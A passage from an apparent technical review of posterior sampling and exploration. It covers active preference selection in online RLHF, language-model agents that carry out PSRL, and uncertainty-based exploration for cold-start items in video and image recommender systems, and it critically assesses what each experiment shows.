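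One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Networks that score both answers together can identify the first pair as not worth showing to a rater.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the original language model, whereas the new agent updates its language model continuously. Part of the gain therefore comes from online training, including a small positive constant in the training signal that stops performance from collapsing. A better control is an online agent that compares random pairs and has no uncertainty estimates. It also did much better than offline RLHF, though not as well as the full method.

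Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted the curve 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b) to the win rates after n choices, with a and b fitted separately for each method. The prediction requires the offline curve to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as they tested.

An infomax rule works well here, although it lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. One likely reason is that the language model now improves during learning, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor answers and the agent wastes fewer comparisons on them. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest this.

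All three teams simulated their raters, so none measured how much human labor the methods would save. The theory also leaves open how accurate a practical reward model has to be. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but their agent draws from an exact posterior.

Posterior sampling doesn't always make much difference. *BOTS* (2025) describes a method for choosing which math problems a small language model should practice, based on estimates of its success rate. The best problems are those it solves only sometimes. With sampling, the share of such problems rose more slowly at first but was steadier later. Sampling had less effect than the method's other settings.

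### Language models that carry out the sampling

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to run PSRL, an algorithm that draws a whole environment and follows that environment's best policy for one episode. Their agent keeps a written description of its current knowledge and uncertainty instead of a probability distribution. One language model reads the description and writes a plausible environment, a second acts as if that environment were real, and a third revises the description after the episode.

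In one task, the agent has eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, and learns after each digit whether it is right, misplaced or absent. Each draw is a complete code, so it includes the dependence between positions. Before any feedback, drawing each digit separately from its marginal distribution would repeat a digit in 28% of codes, none of which could be right. The agent beat three earlier designs for language-model agents on this task and on the word game Wordle.

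The quality of the draws is less certain. Arumugam and Griffiths tested a bandit with five actions, one of which pays 60% of the time and the others 40%. The results depended strongly on temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. Even at a temperature of 1, the sampled environment often favored whichever action had succeeded most so far, so the agent was nearly greedy. At 1.2 it had lower regret over 100 steps than exact Thompson sampling, but the comparison used only 20 runs. Low regret doesn't show that the draws match the posterior, since an agent that explores too little can do well for 100 steps. The exact posterior in this bandit is a set of Beta distributions, so one could compare the draws with it directly.

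Two other failures came from an incomplete list of hypotheses and from planning errors. In a customer-service task, the agent's initial list of possible problems sometimes left out the real one, though even then none of the other designs did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the list included the real problem, without identifying it, the agent did far better than the other designs. In a three-state version of RiverSwim, where the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model. Planning errors returned when the river was longer. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may plan better.

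The comparisons show that an explicit sampling procedure can beat agents that have to work out how to explore on their own. Only the temperature test varies the accuracy of the draws while keeping the rest fixed. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) cites the results to support using PSRL as a template for language agents.

### An epinet for new videos

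Recommender systems have a cold-start problem. A new video has few views, so the system can't predict well who will like it, and if its estimate is too low, it never shows the video and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested an epinet on Facebook Reels videos with fewer than 10,000 views.

The system combines user and video features and passes them to a base network plus an epinet with an index of five numbers. For each request, it draws one index, scores all the available videos with it, and proposes the highest-scoring ones. Because the videos share an index, their sampled scores include dependence between videos. A separate ranking system then decides which proposals users see.

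The test lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. The epinet group saw 17% more of these new videos overall, with the largest increases for those with the fewest views. Likes per view also rose most for videos with few views, and users finished videos more often at every level of popularity. Gains in watch score, which measures whether someone watched enough of a video, were less significant, although it was the only signal the epinet was trained on.

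The test doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, let alone that of joint prediction. The control system was greedy and had neither the epinet nor the base network that accompanied it, so the gains could come from better average predictions. This is more plausible because the ranking system accepted more of the epinet's proposals, as one would expect if they matched users to videos better. Both systems also trained on data pooled from many sources, and the epinet group contributed only a tiny share, so better exploration could do little to improve the data. Jeon and colleagues argue, however, that the users' features differed enough for each group to learn mostly from its own data. A control with the same base network and no random index would settle the question.

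### Uncertainty about each item

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran a better controlled test on a Google short-video platform. They kept the production network's predictions and added random noise to each video's score, so the groups were meant to differ only in the sampling. The noise variance came from Bayesian regression on the last layer. Each group received 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. Positive feedback on recently published videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

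The system draws each video's score separately, so it uses per-item posteriors (b) and ignores dependence in the draw. As in the shared-mean problem, the winner among hundreds of uncertain candidates is often the one with the luckiest draw. The test shows that sampling beats not sampling. Adding noise of the same size to every video could show whether the accuracy of the variances matters.

Su and colleagues also explain that ordinary tests can miss the benefits of exploration because the control group starts seeing the good videos that the test group discovers. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. In this design, they reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos without using a posterior or any other estimate of uncertainty. The number of videos that went on to receive more than 100 positive interactions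 within a week still rose by 119%.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, that adds a bonus to the scores of uncertain items. It compares bonuses based on two measures of uncertainty. The simple bonus depends only on how many times users have seen the item. The other comes from regression on the network's last-layer features, so it shrinks when users have seen many similar items. The table gives the increases in user engagement on one part of the service.

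| Change | All new content | Content with little feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pool of new items to explore | +7.75% | +16.92% |
| Better features for the ranking model | +5.57% | +18.52% |
| Bonus from view counts | +2.95% | +3.12% |
| Feature-based bonus, compared with view counts | +5.83% | +5.32% |

The last row is the best field evidence that the quality of uncertainty estimates matters, because both versions use an upper-confidence bonus. But that comparison concerns each item's own uncertainty and how results for one item update others. The system makes no random draw in it, and nobody scored the system's joint predictions. Pinterest also kept the simple bonus in some parts of its system because it is easier to run and interpret.

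The second row concerns ordinary prediction. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that their models underestimated new content and overestimated old content, and that correcting these errors reduced the need for deliberate exploration. Marginal accuracy varied enough here to matter a great deal, whereas in the neural bandits, tuning had made it nearly equal across methods.

An inaccurate prior causes a similar problem for Thompson sampling. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that the usual Beta(1, 1) prior gives every new item an average success rate of 50%, far above what most items achieve. If the current best item succeeds 5% of the time, a new item beats it in 95% of draws at first, and that chance falls below 5% only after 58 failures in a row. The paper instead sets the prior mean so that a new item beats the current best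 with a chosen probability. In a test on thumbnails for millions of users, this raised the rate at which people went on to watch the video and reduced wasted views.
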